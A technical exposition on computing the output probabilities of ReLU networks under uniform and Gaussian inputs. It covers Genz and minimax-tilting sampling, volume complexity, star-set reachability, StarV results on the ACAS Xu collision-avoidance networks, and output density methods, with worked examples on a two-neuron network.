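With many inputs, the polynomials become long too. If ten independent inputs each follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution, their joint density has degree 20, and after the change of coordinates it can have 30 million coefficients on each simplex. Baldoni and colleagues prove that integrating a polynomial over a simplex takes polynomial time if the degree is fixed, but here the degree is twice the number of inputs. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary polynomials. They build a quadratic polynomial from a graph and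 show that the integral of a high enough power of it determines the size of the graph's largest clique, a set of nodes that are all connected to each other.

Powers of a single linear function are much easier to integrate. For these, *Software for Exact Integration of Polynomials over Polyhedra* (2011) uses a formula by Michel Brion with one term per vertex of the simplex, which works if the linear function is not constant along any edge. In experiments by Baldoni and colleagues, integrating the 1,000th power of a linear function over a simplex in 100 dimensions took 11 seconds. A general monomial must first be written as a sum of such powers. For degree 10, this took an average of 6 seconds with 10 variables and 106 seconds with 30, on processors that were slow by 2008 standards.

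### Gaussian inputs

The integral of a Gaussian density over a general polytope has no exact formula, but a few shapes are easy. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is a product of differences of Φ, the cdf of the standard normal distribution. The probability of a half-space, P(w·X ≤ t), takes a single evaluation of Φ in any number of dimensions, because the weighted sum w·X of Gaussian inputs is itself Gaussian.

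Both shapes help with the example on the square. We keep the network f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) but let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussians with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/4. The input now falls outside the square with probability 0.089, and the four triangles extend into infinite wedges. Let U = x₁ − x₂ and V = x₁ + x₂ − 1 be the two pre-activations. Both have mean 0 and variance 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. Their covariance is Var(x₁) − Var(x₂) = 0, so they are independent.

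With both neurons off, f is 0, so the whole wedge counts and contributes probability 1/4. With only the first neuron on, the conditions 0 < U ≤ 1/2 and V ≤ 0 describe a box in the rotated coordinates. Since 1/2 is √2 standard deviations, the box has probability (Φ(√2) − ½)/2 = 0.211. The wedge with only the second neuron on contributes the same amount.

With both neurons on, the piece is the triangle with corners (1/2, 1/2), (3/4, 1/4) and (3/4, 3/4). It isn't a box in either set of coordinates, but rotating it around the mean in steps of 90 degrees gives four triangles that fill the square from 1/4 to 3/4 in both coordinates. The Gaussian density is the same in all directions, so each triangle has the same probability. The square extends one standard deviation from the mean on every side, so its probability is (2Φ(1) − 1)² = 0.466, and the original triangle's is a quarter of that, 0.117.

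| Neurons on | Uniform input | Gaussian input |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| first only | 0.188 | 0.211 |
| second only | 0.188 | 0.211 |
| both | 0.063 | 0.117 |
| P(f ≤ 1/2) | 0.688 | 0.788 |

The probability is higher for the Gaussian input because it is more likely to be near the centre of the square, where f is small.

To see why a general polygon has no such formula, put the mean at the origin and scale the axes so that both variances are 1. Lines from the mean to the corners and perpendiculars to the sides turn any polygon into right triangles with a corner at the mean, some of which we have to subtract if the mean lies outside. Consider one of these triangles, with angle β at the mean and distance h from the mean to the opposite side. In the direction θ, the triangle extends to the distance h/cos θ. Integrating over the distance can be done exactly and leaves

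$$\frac1{2\pi}\int_0^{\beta}\Bigl(1-e^{-h^2/(2\cos^2\theta)}\Bigr)\,d\theta.$$

For β = 45°, eight copies of the triangle form a square, so the integral equals (2Φ(h) − 1)²/8. For most other angles, no such tiling exists and the integral can't be written in terms of Φ. If we restrict the Gaussian input to the unit square, every piece still splits into 45° triangles, and the formula gives P(f ≤ 1/2) = 0.823. If we also lower the threshold from 1/2 to 1/4, the bottom piece has a corner at (1/4, 0). The line from the mean to this corner creates right triangles with angles of 26.6° and 71.6° at the mean, which must be integrated numerically.

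A computer can evaluate a one-dimensional integral like this to about 15 digits in a fraction of a second. But only the distance can be integrated out this way, so for a network with d inputs, an integral over d − 1 angles remains for each polytope. With ten inputs, a grid with 100 points per angle would need 10¹⁸ points.

### Sampling one coordinate at a time

If we integrate over a polytope one variable at a time, the limits of each variable depend on the others. Baldoni and colleagues note that working out all the limits can produce exponentially many cases. In 1992, Alan Genz published a method that avoids this by choosing random values for the earlier variables, so that the limits of the next one are fixed numbers. Botev (2016), in *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions*, calls it the most accurate general method before his own and the default in Fortran, Matlab and R.

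The method first shifts and scales the input to obtain independent standard normal variables z₁, …, z_d. A rotation leaves their distribution unchanged, and one can choose it so that the first inequality involves only z₁, the second only z₁ and z₂, and so on. The algorithm then repeats these steps many times:

1. Compute the probability that z₁ lies within its limits.
2. Draw a value of z₁ from the normal distribution restricted to those limits.
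3. Insert this value into the limits for z₂, compute the probability of that interval and draw z₂ from it.
4. Continue to the last variable, which needs an interval probability but no draw.
5. Multiply all the interval probabilities.

The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the integral.

For the triangle with both neurons on, let z₁ and z₂ be x₁ and x₂ measured in standard deviations from the mean. Then z₁ lies between 0 and 1, and z₂ lies between −z₁ and z₁. The first interval has probability Φ(1) − Φ(0) = 0.341, so we can sample z₁ by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting z₁ = Φ⁻¹(0.5 + 0.341u). The second interval then has probability 2Φ(z₁) − 1 = 0.683u, and the product of the two probabilities is 0.233u. Since u is 1/2 on average, the mean of this product is 0.117, as before. Other triangles lead to a more complicated function of u, so they need sampling.

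With 10,000 draws, the standard error of this estimate is 0.0007, compared with 0.003 if we drew 10,000 inputs and counted those in the triangle. Using 10,000 equally spaced values of u, all shifted by the same random amount, reduces the error to at most 0.000012. This is called quasi-Monte Carlo sampling. It also works in several dimensions, where special sequences replace the equal spacing. The error shrinks roughly like (ln n)^d/n for n points in d dimensions, rather than like 1/√n, as it does for random points. To estimate the remaining error, Botev repeats the calculation with 12 random shifts and measures how much the results differ.

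*On Multivariate t and Gauss Probabilities in R* (Hothorn, Bretz and Genz) describes the package mvtnorm, which uses the same approach. In an example with three correlated variables, mvtnorm computes a probability of 0.828 with an estimated error of 0.0000005. The package also contains a deterministic algorithm by Tetsuhisa Miwa, which *New Numerical Algorithm for Multivariate Normal Probabilities in Package mvtnorm* (Mi, Miwa and Hothorn, 2009) compares with the sampling method. The running time of Miwa's algorithm grows with d!, and Botev considers it too slow for more than ten dimensions.

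Botev assumes that there are no more constraints than dimensions, where a constraint can have both a lower and an upper limit. Activation regions can violate this assumption. A box satisfies it because each pair of parallel sides counts as one constraint, but a triangle has no parallel sides and so needs three constraints in two dimensions. The sequential method still works if each variable is drawn within the tightest limits that apply to it, as z₂ was above. If the limits contradict each other, the draw counts as zero.

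Chaudhari and Moura instead treat the pre-activations of all hidden neurons as one Gaussian vector. The region then becomes an orthant, a set in which each coordinate has a fixed sign, and standard software can compute its Gaussian probability. This reduces the number of variables if the network has fewer hidden neurons than inputs. If it has more, the covariance matrix is singular and needs a further transformation. Chaudhari and Moura also suggest ignoring the correlations and report that this works reasonably well in practice, but the approximation can be far off. For our triangle, treating the condition f ≤ 1/2 as a third neuron and ignoring its correlation with the other two gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.841 = 0.210, while the correct value is 0.117.

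### Minimax tilting

Genz's method draws each variable without accounting for the range it leaves for the later ones. In the triangle, a small z₁ leaves a very narrow range for z₂, so many draws contribute little and a few contribute a lot. This is a serious problem when the probability is tiny. Botev warns that the draws can then give similar values, making the estimated error small even though the true error is huge, because the important values have not yet been drawn.

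His remedy is to shift the mean of each variable before drawing it and to correct for the shift with a weight. If $\mu_k$ is the shift of variable k, and $l_k$ and $u_k$ are its current limits, each draw contributes

$$\exp\Bigl(-x\cdot\mu+\tfrac12\|\mu\|^2\Bigr)\ \prod_{k=1}^{d}\bigl(\Phi(u_k-\mu_k)-\Phi(l_k-\mu_k)\bigr).$$

The choice of μ affects the spread but not the average. Botev chooses the μ that minimises the largest possible contribution, hence the name "minimax tilting". He proves that this problem has a unique solution and that standard optimisation methods can find it. In his examples, finding it took far less time than the sampling.

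The largest contribution is also an upper bound on the probability, since an average can't exceed its largest term. In our triangle, the contribution without a shift was 0.233u, so the bound is 0.233. Shifting the mean of z₁ to 1.5 lowers the bound to 0.137, much closer to the true probability of 0.117. Botev also derives a lower bound, which differs from the upper bound by only 5 percent on a test problem with 50 variables and a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵³.

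Botev compared both methods on several test problems, using the same number of quasi-Monte Carlo points for each. The percentages are estimated relative errors.

| Test problem | Genz | Minimax tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, each between 1/2 and 1 | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| 20 variables, each between 1/2 and 1 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 100 variables, each between 0 and 1 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 100 variables, each above −1/2, median of 100 random correlation matrices | 1.00% | 0.17% |
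| the same, worst of the 100 | 9.14% | 0.44% |

Genz's method gave no meaningful result above 25 variables on the first type of problem. Its errors on the last type are moderate, and most network regions have few inputs, so this older method is often good enough. Tilting matters most when the target set is a rare failure far from the mean.

Relative errors are also easier to control when summing over regions. If each integral is within 0.1 percent of its true value, so is the total, however many regions there are. Absolute errors of 0.0000005 in each of a million regions could add up to 0.5 in the worst case, although independent random errors would largely cancel and leave a total error of about 0.0005.

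### What more inputs do to the difficulty

For a fixed number of inputs, computing the exact volume of a region takes polynomial time. The *Volume* entry in a catalogue of polytope problems hosted by the Technical University of Darmstadt outlines the procedure: compute all vertices and faces, triangulate the polytope and add the volumes of the simplices. The number of inputs appears in the exponent of the running time, so the computation can still be too slow when there are many inputs.

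If the number of inputs may vary, the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Dyer and Frieze (1988) prove in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron* that computing the volume is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, whether the polyhedron is given by its facets or its vertices. The permanent has the same terms as the determinant but adds them all, and computing it is a standard #P-hard problem.

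A single inequality is enough to make the volume hard. Suppose that the input is uniform on the unit cube and we want P(w·X ≤ t) for positive weights w. Lawrence gives the formula

$$P(w\cdot X\le t)=\frac{1}{d!\,w_1\cdots w_d}\sum_{v\in\{0,1\}^d}(-1)^{|v|}\,\max(0,\ t-w\cdot v)^d,$$

where |v| is the number of ones in v. The sum runs over all 2^d corners of the cube, which is over a billion for 30 inputs, and Lawrence cites Dyer and Frieze for a proof that computing this volume is #P-hard. The region sum can therefore be hard even for a network with no hidden neurons and only one region. For Gaussian inputs, the same question takes one evaluation of Φ.

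Even writing down the exact volume can take too long. Lawrence constructs polytopes in d dimensions with only 2d inequalities whose volume is a fraction with a denominator divisible by every prime between 2^d and 2^(d+1). For d = 20 there are 73,586 such primes, so the denominator has more than 1.4 million binary digits. Rounding to ten digits avoids this problem, but the exact calculation is still #P-hard.

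Approximating the volume with a randomised algorithm is much easier. In 1989, Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan found an algorithm that, for any ε, returns a value within a factor of 1 ± ε of the volume with probability at least 3/4. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the input and in 1/ε. Repeating it and taking the median raises the probability of success as close to 1 as desired.

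The algorithm starts with a simple body of known volume, such as a ball, and builds a chain of convex bodies, each moderately larger than the last, that ends with the polytope. A random walk produces nearly uniform points in each body, and the share of points that also lie in the previous body estimates the ratio of the previous volume to the current one. Dividing the known volume by all these ratios gives an estimate of the polytope's volume. Sampling directly from a large box would fail in high dimensions, because the polytope may fill so little of the box that no sampled point lands in it. The same approach works for Gaussian densities, with a random walk that favours points of higher density.

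An algorithm that can only query one point at a time needs randomness to approximate volume quickly. Lovasz and Simonovits (1993) describe results for a convex body given by a separation oracle, a subroutine that either confirms that a point lies in the body or returns a hyperplane separating the point from it. With only this oracle, any deterministic algorithm needs exponential time to approximate the volume, even if a very large error is acceptable. Activation regions are given by explicit inequalities, so this result doesn't rule out a fast deterministic approximation for them.

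Triangulation gives the volume of a convex polytope in polynomial time only if the number of inputs is fixed, and random sampling gives only an approximation. Papers on ReLU networks do not always make these limits clear. In *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, for example, Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser (2022) write that determining the volume "is a polynomial problem" and cite both methods, though they add that the approximate methods are hard to apply to networks with many inputs. The best approximate methods they cite take on the order of N·d⁴ steps for N inequalities and d inputs. This is about 6,000 steps for ten inequalities and five inputs, but about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps for a single region with 1,000 inequalities and the 784 inputs of a digit classifier.

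## How do star sets carry a Gaussian input through a network?

The region sum requires the inequalities that define each region and the affine map that the network computes on it. A star set stores both and takes little computation to update at each layer. If we also attach a Gaussian distribution, the probability of each piece of the output becomes one Gaussian integral over a polytope, which the sampling methods of Genz and Botev can estimate.

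### Centre, basis vectors and constraints

A star set, or star for short, has the form

$$\Theta=\{\,c+V\alpha\ :\ C\alpha\le d\,\}.$$

The vector c is the centre, the columns of the matrix V are the basis vectors, and α is a vector of coefficients. The inequalities Cα ≤ d confine the coefficients to a polytope, and the star is the image of that polytope under the map c + Vα. Every polytope is a star, since we can take c = 0 and V = I and keep its inequalities. Engineers first used stars to analyse linear dynamical systems, and Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied them to ReLU networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

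An affine layer with weights W and bias b changes only the centre and the basis vectors, because

$$W(c+V\alpha)+b=(Wc+b)+(WV)\alpha.$$

Adding a linear inequality on the points of the star changes only its constraints. If x = c + Vα must satisfy Hx ≤ g, then the coefficients α must satisfy (HV)α ≤ g − Hc, so we append the rows of HV to C and the entries of g − Hc to d.

The first of these operations is much harder if we store a set directly as {x : Ax ≤ b}. When W has an inverse, we can replace A by AW⁻¹ and adjust b, but most layers have no inverse. For a layer that takes 50 numbers to five, for example, we must eliminate 45 variables from the inequalities, which can produce an enormous number of new inequalities. Tran and colleagues identify this mapping as the slow step in an older method based on polyhedra, and their star version was more than 70 times faster.

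The ReLUs follow the same splitting procedure that finds the activation regions. On a given star, neuron i has pre-activation $c_i+V_i\alpha$, where $V_i$ is row i of V. If the neuron is on throughout the star, nothing changes, and if it is off throughout, we set $c_i$ and $V_i$ to zero. Otherwise the neuron is unstable and we split the star in two:

- For the half where the neuron is on, we add the inequality $-V_i\alpha\le c_i$ and leave c and V alone.
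- For the half where it is off, we add $V_i\alpha\le -c_i$ and then set $c_i$ and $V_i$ to zero.

A split therefore adds one inequality to each half but no new coefficients. If the input star has p inequalities and the network has n hidden neurons, an output star has at most n + p inequalities.

If we start with α = x, then V and c are the matrix M and vector m of the splitting algorithm, and each final star corresponds to one region. Stars reduce the bookkeeping but not the number of regions. The 2019 pseudocode can produce extra stars, because it computes each neuron's range once per layer, before any splits. It may later split a star that lies entirely on one side of zero, which makes one of the two new stars empty. A linear program can detect an empty star by checking whether any α satisfies its constraints. An undetected empty star has probability zero, so it wastes time without changing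 the sum.

Other piecewise linear activation functions need only small changes to the ReLU step. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) work out the rules for several of them in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*. Leaky ReLU, for instance, multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, so on the off half we multiply $c_i$ and $V_i$ by that constant.

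### A Gaussian on the coefficients

A Gaussian vector remains Gaussian after an affine layer, but not after a ReLU, which puts all the probability of negative values at zero. After a few layers, the distribution is a mixture that would be hard to describe directly. A ProbStar (probabilistic star) avoids this by keeping a fixed distribution on the coefficients α.

Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines a ProbStar as a star together with a normal distribution for α, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Its probability is

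$$P(C\alpha\le d),\qquad \alpha\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma).$$

The centre and basis vectors do not appear in this formula because they only determine where the outputs lie. The star's probability depends on its constraints, so we can still compute it even if a layer flattens the star to a line segment or a single point.

To model an input with mean c and covariance matrix S, we factor S as VVᵀ and let the coefficients be independent standard normal variables. V does not have to be square. If an image has 784 pixels but the noise has only two independent directions, V has 784 rows and two columns, so all the integrals are two-dimensional.

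The input star's constraints usually include a box, so some of the Gaussian's probability lies outside the star. A ProbStar does not rescale the distribution to compensate, so the input star has a probability below 1, and the probabilities of the output stars add up to that value.

### Tracing the unit square

We can trace the network f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with

$$c=\begin{pmatrix}1/2\\1/2\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}1/4&0\\0&1/4\end{pmatrix},\qquad |\alpha_1|\le2,\quad|\alpha_2|\le2.$$

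The coefficients are independent standard normal variables, so each input has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/4, as in the earlier Gaussian example. The constraints restrict the input to the unit square, which has probability (2Φ(2) − 1)² = 0.911.

The first layer has weight rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) and bias (0, −1). The new centre is (0, 0), and the new basis matrix has rows (1/4, −1/4) and (1/4, 1/4), so the pre-activations are (α₁ − α₂)/4 and (α₁ + α₂)/4. Both range from −1 to 1, so the two neurons split the set into four stars. By symmetry, each star has probability 0.228, a quarter of the total. The output layer adds the two rows of each star.

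| Neurons on | Added constraints | f | Where f > 1/2 | Probability of that part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | α₁ ≤ α₂, α₁ ≤ −α₂ | 0 | nowhere | 0 |
| first only | α₁ ≥ α₂, α₁ ≤ −α₂ | (α₁ − α₂)/4 | α₁ − α₂ > 2 | 0.025 |
| second only | α₁ ≤ α₂, α₁ ≥ −α₂ | (α₁ + α₂)/4 | α₁ + α₂ > 2 | 0.025 |
| both | α₁ ≥ α₂, α₁ ≥ −α₂ | α₁/2 | α₁ > 1 | 0.111 |

In the first row, every entry of V is zero and the output is 0. The row's probability, 0.228, is the point mass at zero in the network's output distribution.

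The last row shows why it matters that all neurons share the same coefficients. Each hidden neuron can output anything between 0 and 1. If we stored only these two ranges, we would bound the sum of the outputs by 2. The star also stores how both neurons depend on α₁ and α₂, so the α₂ terms cancel when we add the outputs. The sum is therefore α₁/2, which is at most 1.

### Unsafe outputs and the inputs that cause them

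Suppose outputs above 1/2 are unsafe. We find the unsafe part of a star by adding the inequalities of the unsafe set to the star's constraints, as in the fourth column of the table. We then solve a linear program to check whether any coefficients satisfy all of them. If none do, the star contributes zero probability and we can skip its integral. The regions do not overlap, so we add the probabilities of the remaining stars' unsafe parts, which gives 0.161.

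The result covers only inputs inside the square, and 0.089 of the Gaussian's probability lies outside it. Over all inputs, the probability of an unsafe output is therefore at least 0.161, if everything outside is safe, and at most 0.250, if everything outside is unsafe. Integrating over the infinite wedges earlier gave P(f ≤ 1/2) = 0.788, so the true value is 0.212. Antal and colleagues extend the star algorithms to unbounded input sets. Their work deals with sets, not probabilities, but without the square's bounds, the same constraints would describe the wedges and give 0.212 directly.

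We can also recover the inputs that cause the unsafe outputs. The coefficients identify the same input at every layer, so we combine the constraints of the unsafe part with the original centre and basis vectors. With both neurons on, the constraints 1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 2 and |α₂| ≤ α₁ describe a trapezium. In the original coordinates, its corners are (3/4, 1/4), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (3/4, 3/4). Tran and colleagues prove that doing this for every star produces the complete set of counterexamples.

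### StarV on the collision-avoidance networks

*StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python tool that implements ProbStars and reports tests of it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons (*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, 2026), so its 300 neurons allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns. The inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left", and a low score favours an advisory.

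Each safety property has its own input box. Property 2 says that "clear of conflict" should not get the highest score in its box, so the unsafe set has four inequalities, one for each of the other scores. *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, by Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, gives the input distribution used in an earlier set of StarV experiments. The inputs are independent Gaussians centred in the box, with each side three standard deviations from the mean. With five inputs, the box has probability (2Φ(3) − 1)⁵ = 0.9866, which matches the value in the 2025 results.

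StarV took about 24 hours to run 90 queries on 16 cores, with individual queries taking between 5 seconds and 2 hours. For property 2 on network 1-6, it found 376,352 output sets, of which 80,621 contained unsafe outputs. That query took 1,287 seconds, so StarV found about 290 sets per second.

More than a fifth of the sets are partly unsafe, but their unsafe parts have a total probability of only 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per set on average. This total may be inaccurate, because the earlier experiments gave 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ for the same query and a Monte Carlo run with ten million samples gave 4 × 10⁻⁷.

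StarV took about 800 times as long on this query as nnenum, a yes-or-no verifier that stops at the first counterexample and finished in 1.6 seconds. NNV, an older star-based tool that also searches for all counterexamples, took 13,740 seconds, so most of the difference comes from covering every region, not from calculating the probability.

The number of regions can differ greatly between networks with the same architecture. *NNV* (2020) lists the number of output sets and the running time for yes-or-no checks of several ACAS Xu networks:

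| Network | Output sets | Seconds | Sets per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 70,631 | 398.5 | 177 |
| 1-2 | 39,529 | 205.9 | 192 |
| 1-3 | 12,274 | 45.6 | 269 |
| 1-6 | 1,266 | 5.7 | 222 |
| 1-7 | 500 | 2.8 | 181 |

The number of sets differs by a factor of 140, while the speed differs by less than a factor of two. The number of neurons is therefore a poor predictor of running time. The input box also affects the number of sets. Network 1-6 produced 1,266 sets here and 376,352 in the StarV query for property 2.

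### Dropping improbable sets

StarV can save time by filtering, which drops any intermediate set whose probability is below a threshold the user chooses. StarV then doesn't have to compute the sets that the dropped set could have produced in later layers.

We don't know what outputs a dropped set would have produced. They might all have been safe, or all unsafe. The lower bound therefore counts none of its probability and the upper bound counts all of it:

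$$\begin{aligned}
\text{lower}&=\sum_{\text{kept sets}}P(\text{unsafe part}),\\
\text{upper}&=\text{lower}+\sum_{\text{dropped sets}}P(\text{whole set}).
\end{aligned}$$

For example, suppose we drop the star with both neurons on in the unit square case. The two other stars with unsafe parts contribute 0.025 each, so the lower bound is 0.050. Adding the dropped star's entire probability of 0.228 gives an upper bound of 0.278. The correct value, 0.161, lies between them.

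With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, filtering reduced the number of output sets for property 2 on network 1-6 from 376,352 to 4,874. The time fell by a much smaller factor, from 1,287 to 228 seconds, partly because filtering also has to estimate the probabilities of intermediate sets. The exact method needs integrals only for the unsafe parts of the final sets.

The bounds became very wide, at 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.054. The lower bound can be smaller than the threshold because StarV compares the threshold with the probability of a whole set, and the unsafe part of a set may be much less probable. The upper bound includes the total probability of the sets StarV dropped, which was about 5.4 percent of the input distribution and thousands of times the probability of the failure. Since each dropped set had a probability below 10⁻⁵, StarV must have dropped at least 5,383 of them.

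Goubault and colleagues reprint the results of the earlier experiments, which used between one and eight cores. These are some of the queries for property 2:

| Network | Exact method | Seconds | Filtered bounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-9 | 0.0010 | 4,561 | 0.0003 to 0.107 | 505 |
| 3-1 | 0.0445 | 1,086 | 0.031 to 0.073 | 203 |
| 4-7 | 0.0410 | 3,408 | 0.021 to 0.108 | 419 |
| 5-3 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 419 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.033 | 140 |

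The upper bound exceeds the lower bound by 0.03 to 0.11 in all four cases, even though the exact probabilities range from about one in a billion to more than 4 percent. The bounds may be accurate enough when failures are common, but they are of little use for showing that failures are rare unless the user lowers the threshold and accepts a longer running time.

The same experiments included networks that control a simulated rocket landing. These networks have only 100 hidden neurons but more inputs than ACAS Xu. For one query, the exact method took 3.6 hours and returned a probability of zero. Filtering reduced the time to 37 minutes but gave an upper bound of 0.105, which doesn't show whether the network ever violates the property.

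One of StarV's published results has filtered bounds that don't enclose the exact probability, as they should in principle. For property 3 on network 1-7, the exact method returned 0.986574, which is the probability of the entire input box, so every input in the box violates the property. The filtered bounds for this query are 0.984972 and 0.985307. The kept and dropped sets together fill the box, so the upper bound should also have been 0.986574. The 0.0013 difference most likely comes from errors in the estimated Gaussian integrals, which the bounds don't account for.

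### Properties that extend over time

When a network controls a machine, safety often depends on a sequence of states. For example, a car may briefly get too close to the one in front, but it should not stay there. ProbStar Temporal Logic describes such properties with operators like "always" and "eventually" over a limited number of time steps. StarV supports this logic for feed-forward networks that control systems with linear dynamics.

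The state at each step is an affine function of the previous state and the network's output, so we can pass a ProbStar through the network and the system repeatedly, splitting it when a neuron is unstable. Each branch gives a sequence of ProbStars that all use the same coefficients α. Conditions at steps 3 and 8, for example, then both become inequalities on α, and we can require both by putting the inequalities in one list.

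Tran applies this to an adaptive cruise control system, where the safe distance is 10 plus 1.4 times the car's own speed. The formula is true if, at some step $t$ between 0 and $T$, the actual distance is at or below the safe distance and stays there through step $t + 5$. For a fixed $t$, this condition is a list of inequalities over six consecutive steps, and the coefficients that satisfy them form a set $S_t$. The coefficients that satisfy the whole formula are the union of $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_T$.

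These sets overlap. If the car stays too close for seven steps in a row, its coefficients belong to two neighbouring sets, and adding the probabilities would count them twice. For two sets, the correct formula is

$$P(S_0\cup S_1)=P(S_0)+P(S_1)-P(S_0\cap S_1).$$

If S₀ required α₁ ≥ 1 and S₁ required α₂ ≥ 1, for independent standard normal coefficients, each set would have probability 0.159 and their intersection 0.025. The union would then have probability 0.292, compared with 0.317 for the plain sum. With more sets, we subtract the probabilities of all pairs, add those of all triples, and continue with alternating signs. This is called inclusion–exclusion. (Tran's formula sums over all j ≠ i, but a program must count each pair only once.)

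Every intersection is again a ProbStar, because intersecting two sets only combines their lists of inequalities. The difficulty is the number of intersections. With T = 10 there are 11 sets on each branch and up to 2,047 terms, and with T = 30 there are up to 2.1 billion terms. Many intersections may be empty, and StarV also offers an approximate method that computes only a lower and an upper bound on the union's probability. One simple lower bound is the probability of the most likely set, since the union contains that set.

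Tran reports a probability of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ for T = 10, 0.019 for T = 20 and 0.012 for T = 30. The decrease from T = 20 to T = 30 can't be right if the formula and the initial states stayed the same. Any sequence that satisfies the formula within 20 steps also satisfies it within 30, so the probability can't fall as T increases.

In another cruise control test, Tran and colleagues compared StarV with NeuroSymbolic, which converts the controlled system and the temporal formula into one large network. StarV took 1.8 seconds for 10 time steps and 29 seconds for 50, while NeuroSymbolic took 13 and 357 seconds. However, NeuroSymbolic computes by how much the system satisfies the formula, while StarV computes a probability. NeuroSymbolic's result was positive for all initial states, and StarV's probability was 0.9512 for every number of steps. If all initial states satisfy the formula, this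 probability is probably just the share of the Gaussian that lies inside the initial set, like the 0.9866 for ACAS Xu.

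## Can the whole output distribution be computed?

For a network with one output, we can choose "output at most y" as the target set and let y vary. The region sum then gives the cdf:

$$F(y)=\sum_{j}\ \int_{\{x\in R_j:\ A_jx+b_j\le y\}}p(x)\,dx.$$

The regions do not depend on y, so we only have to find them once. We can also reuse many of the integrals. We add a region's entire probability if its largest output is at most y, and nothing if its smallest output is above y. Only regions whose outputs lie on both sides of y need a new integral.

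For f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with uniform inputs on the unit square, we can solve for all y between 0 and 1 at once. The left triangle contributes 1/4. In the bottom triangle, f exceeds y on a corner of area (1 − y)²/4, which leaves 1/4 − (1 − y)²/4, and the top triangle contributes the same amount. The right triangle contributes y²/4. The sum is

$$F(y)=\tfrac14+y-\tfrac{y^2}{4},$$

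which gives 11/16 at y = 1/2, as before.

The cdf F is piecewise polynomial if the input density is. For d inputs and a density of degree t, each piece of F has degree at most d + t, and the formula can only change at values that the network takes at a vertex. In practice, people usually evaluate F on a grid of thresholds. Because a cdf never decreases, its values at two neighbouring grid points bound its values between them.

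With several outputs, F(y) is the probability that each output is at most its own threshold. A grid with 100 thresholds for each of ten outputs would have 10²⁰ points, so a full table is practical only for a few outputs.

### The output density

In the example, the derivative of F is 1 − y/2 for y between 0 and 1, which is the density of the continuous part of the output. The remaining probability of 1/4 is the point mass at 0.

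We can also compute the density directly. If $A_j$ has an inverse, only one input in region j can produce the output y, and the region contributes $p(A_j^{-1}(y-b_j))/|\det A_j|$. *VeriFlow* (2024) applies this formula to flow models, which are networks designed to be invertible. Most networks have fewer outputs than inputs, so a whole slice of a region produces the same output. For this case, Krapf and colleagues prove that region j contributes

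$$q_j(y)=\frac{1}{|\det\tilde A_j|}\int_{\{x\in R_j:\ A_jx+b_j=y\}}p(x)\,dx,$$

where $\tilde A_j$ is $A_j$ restricted to the input directions that change the output. (Their formula for networks omits the absolute value.) With a single output, $|\det\tilde A_j|$ is the length of the row vector $A_j$.

In the bottom triangle, f = x₁ − x₂ and the row vector has length √2. The slice where f = y is a segment of length √2(1 − y)/2, so the triangle contributes (1 − y)/2. The top triangle again contributes the same. In the right triangle, the slice has length y and the row vector has length 2, so the contribution is y/2. The three contributions add up to 1 − y/2, the derivative we found above.

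The left triangle needs separate treatment because every input there gives the output 0. The determinant is therefore 1 by convention, and the integral runs over the whole triangle. The result, 1/4, is a probability and not a density, so we must not add it to the other contributions at y = 0. Krapf and colleagues handle this by giving each flat piece of the output its own density, per unit length on a segment or per unit area on a polygon. However, they write all the contributions as one sum, so a program should group the regions by the dimension of their images.

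The density can also be written without mentioning regions. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) treats the layers of a leaky ReLU network as a Markov chain, in which each layer depends only on the one before. It multiplies the input density by one delta function per layer, which fixes that layer at its correct value, and integrates over the input and all hidden values. The regions reappear when the integral is evaluated, because a leaky ReLU has a different slope on each side of zero.

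### Approximating the density on a grid

For most input densities, the integral over a slice has no closed form. Krapf and colleagues therefore approximate the input density with a piecewise constant one. Their method, Piecewise Linear Transformation (PLT), has these steps:

1. Cut each region into simplices.
2. Divide every edge into b parts, which splits a simplex in d dimensions into b^d smaller ones of equal volume. Choose b large enough that all edges are shorter than a chosen length ε.
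3. On each small simplex, replace the density with the average of its values at the vertices.
4. Multiply this average by the simplex's volume to get its probability.
5. Run the network at the simplex's centre and add the probability to the output bin that contains the result.

Without step 2, the bottom triangle's entire probability of 1/4 in our example would go into the bin containing 1/3, the output at the triangle's centre. With b = 10, step 2 splits the triangle into 100 small triangles, and the outputs within each differ by at most 1/10. The computed value of F(1/2) must then lie between F(0.4) = 0.61 and F(0.6) = 0.76.

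Krapf and colleagues prove that the bin probabilities become arbitrarily accurate as the simplices shrink, but the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of uncertain inputs. For b = 100, each simplex is split into a million smaller ones if there are three uncertain inputs, and into 10²⁰ if there are ten.

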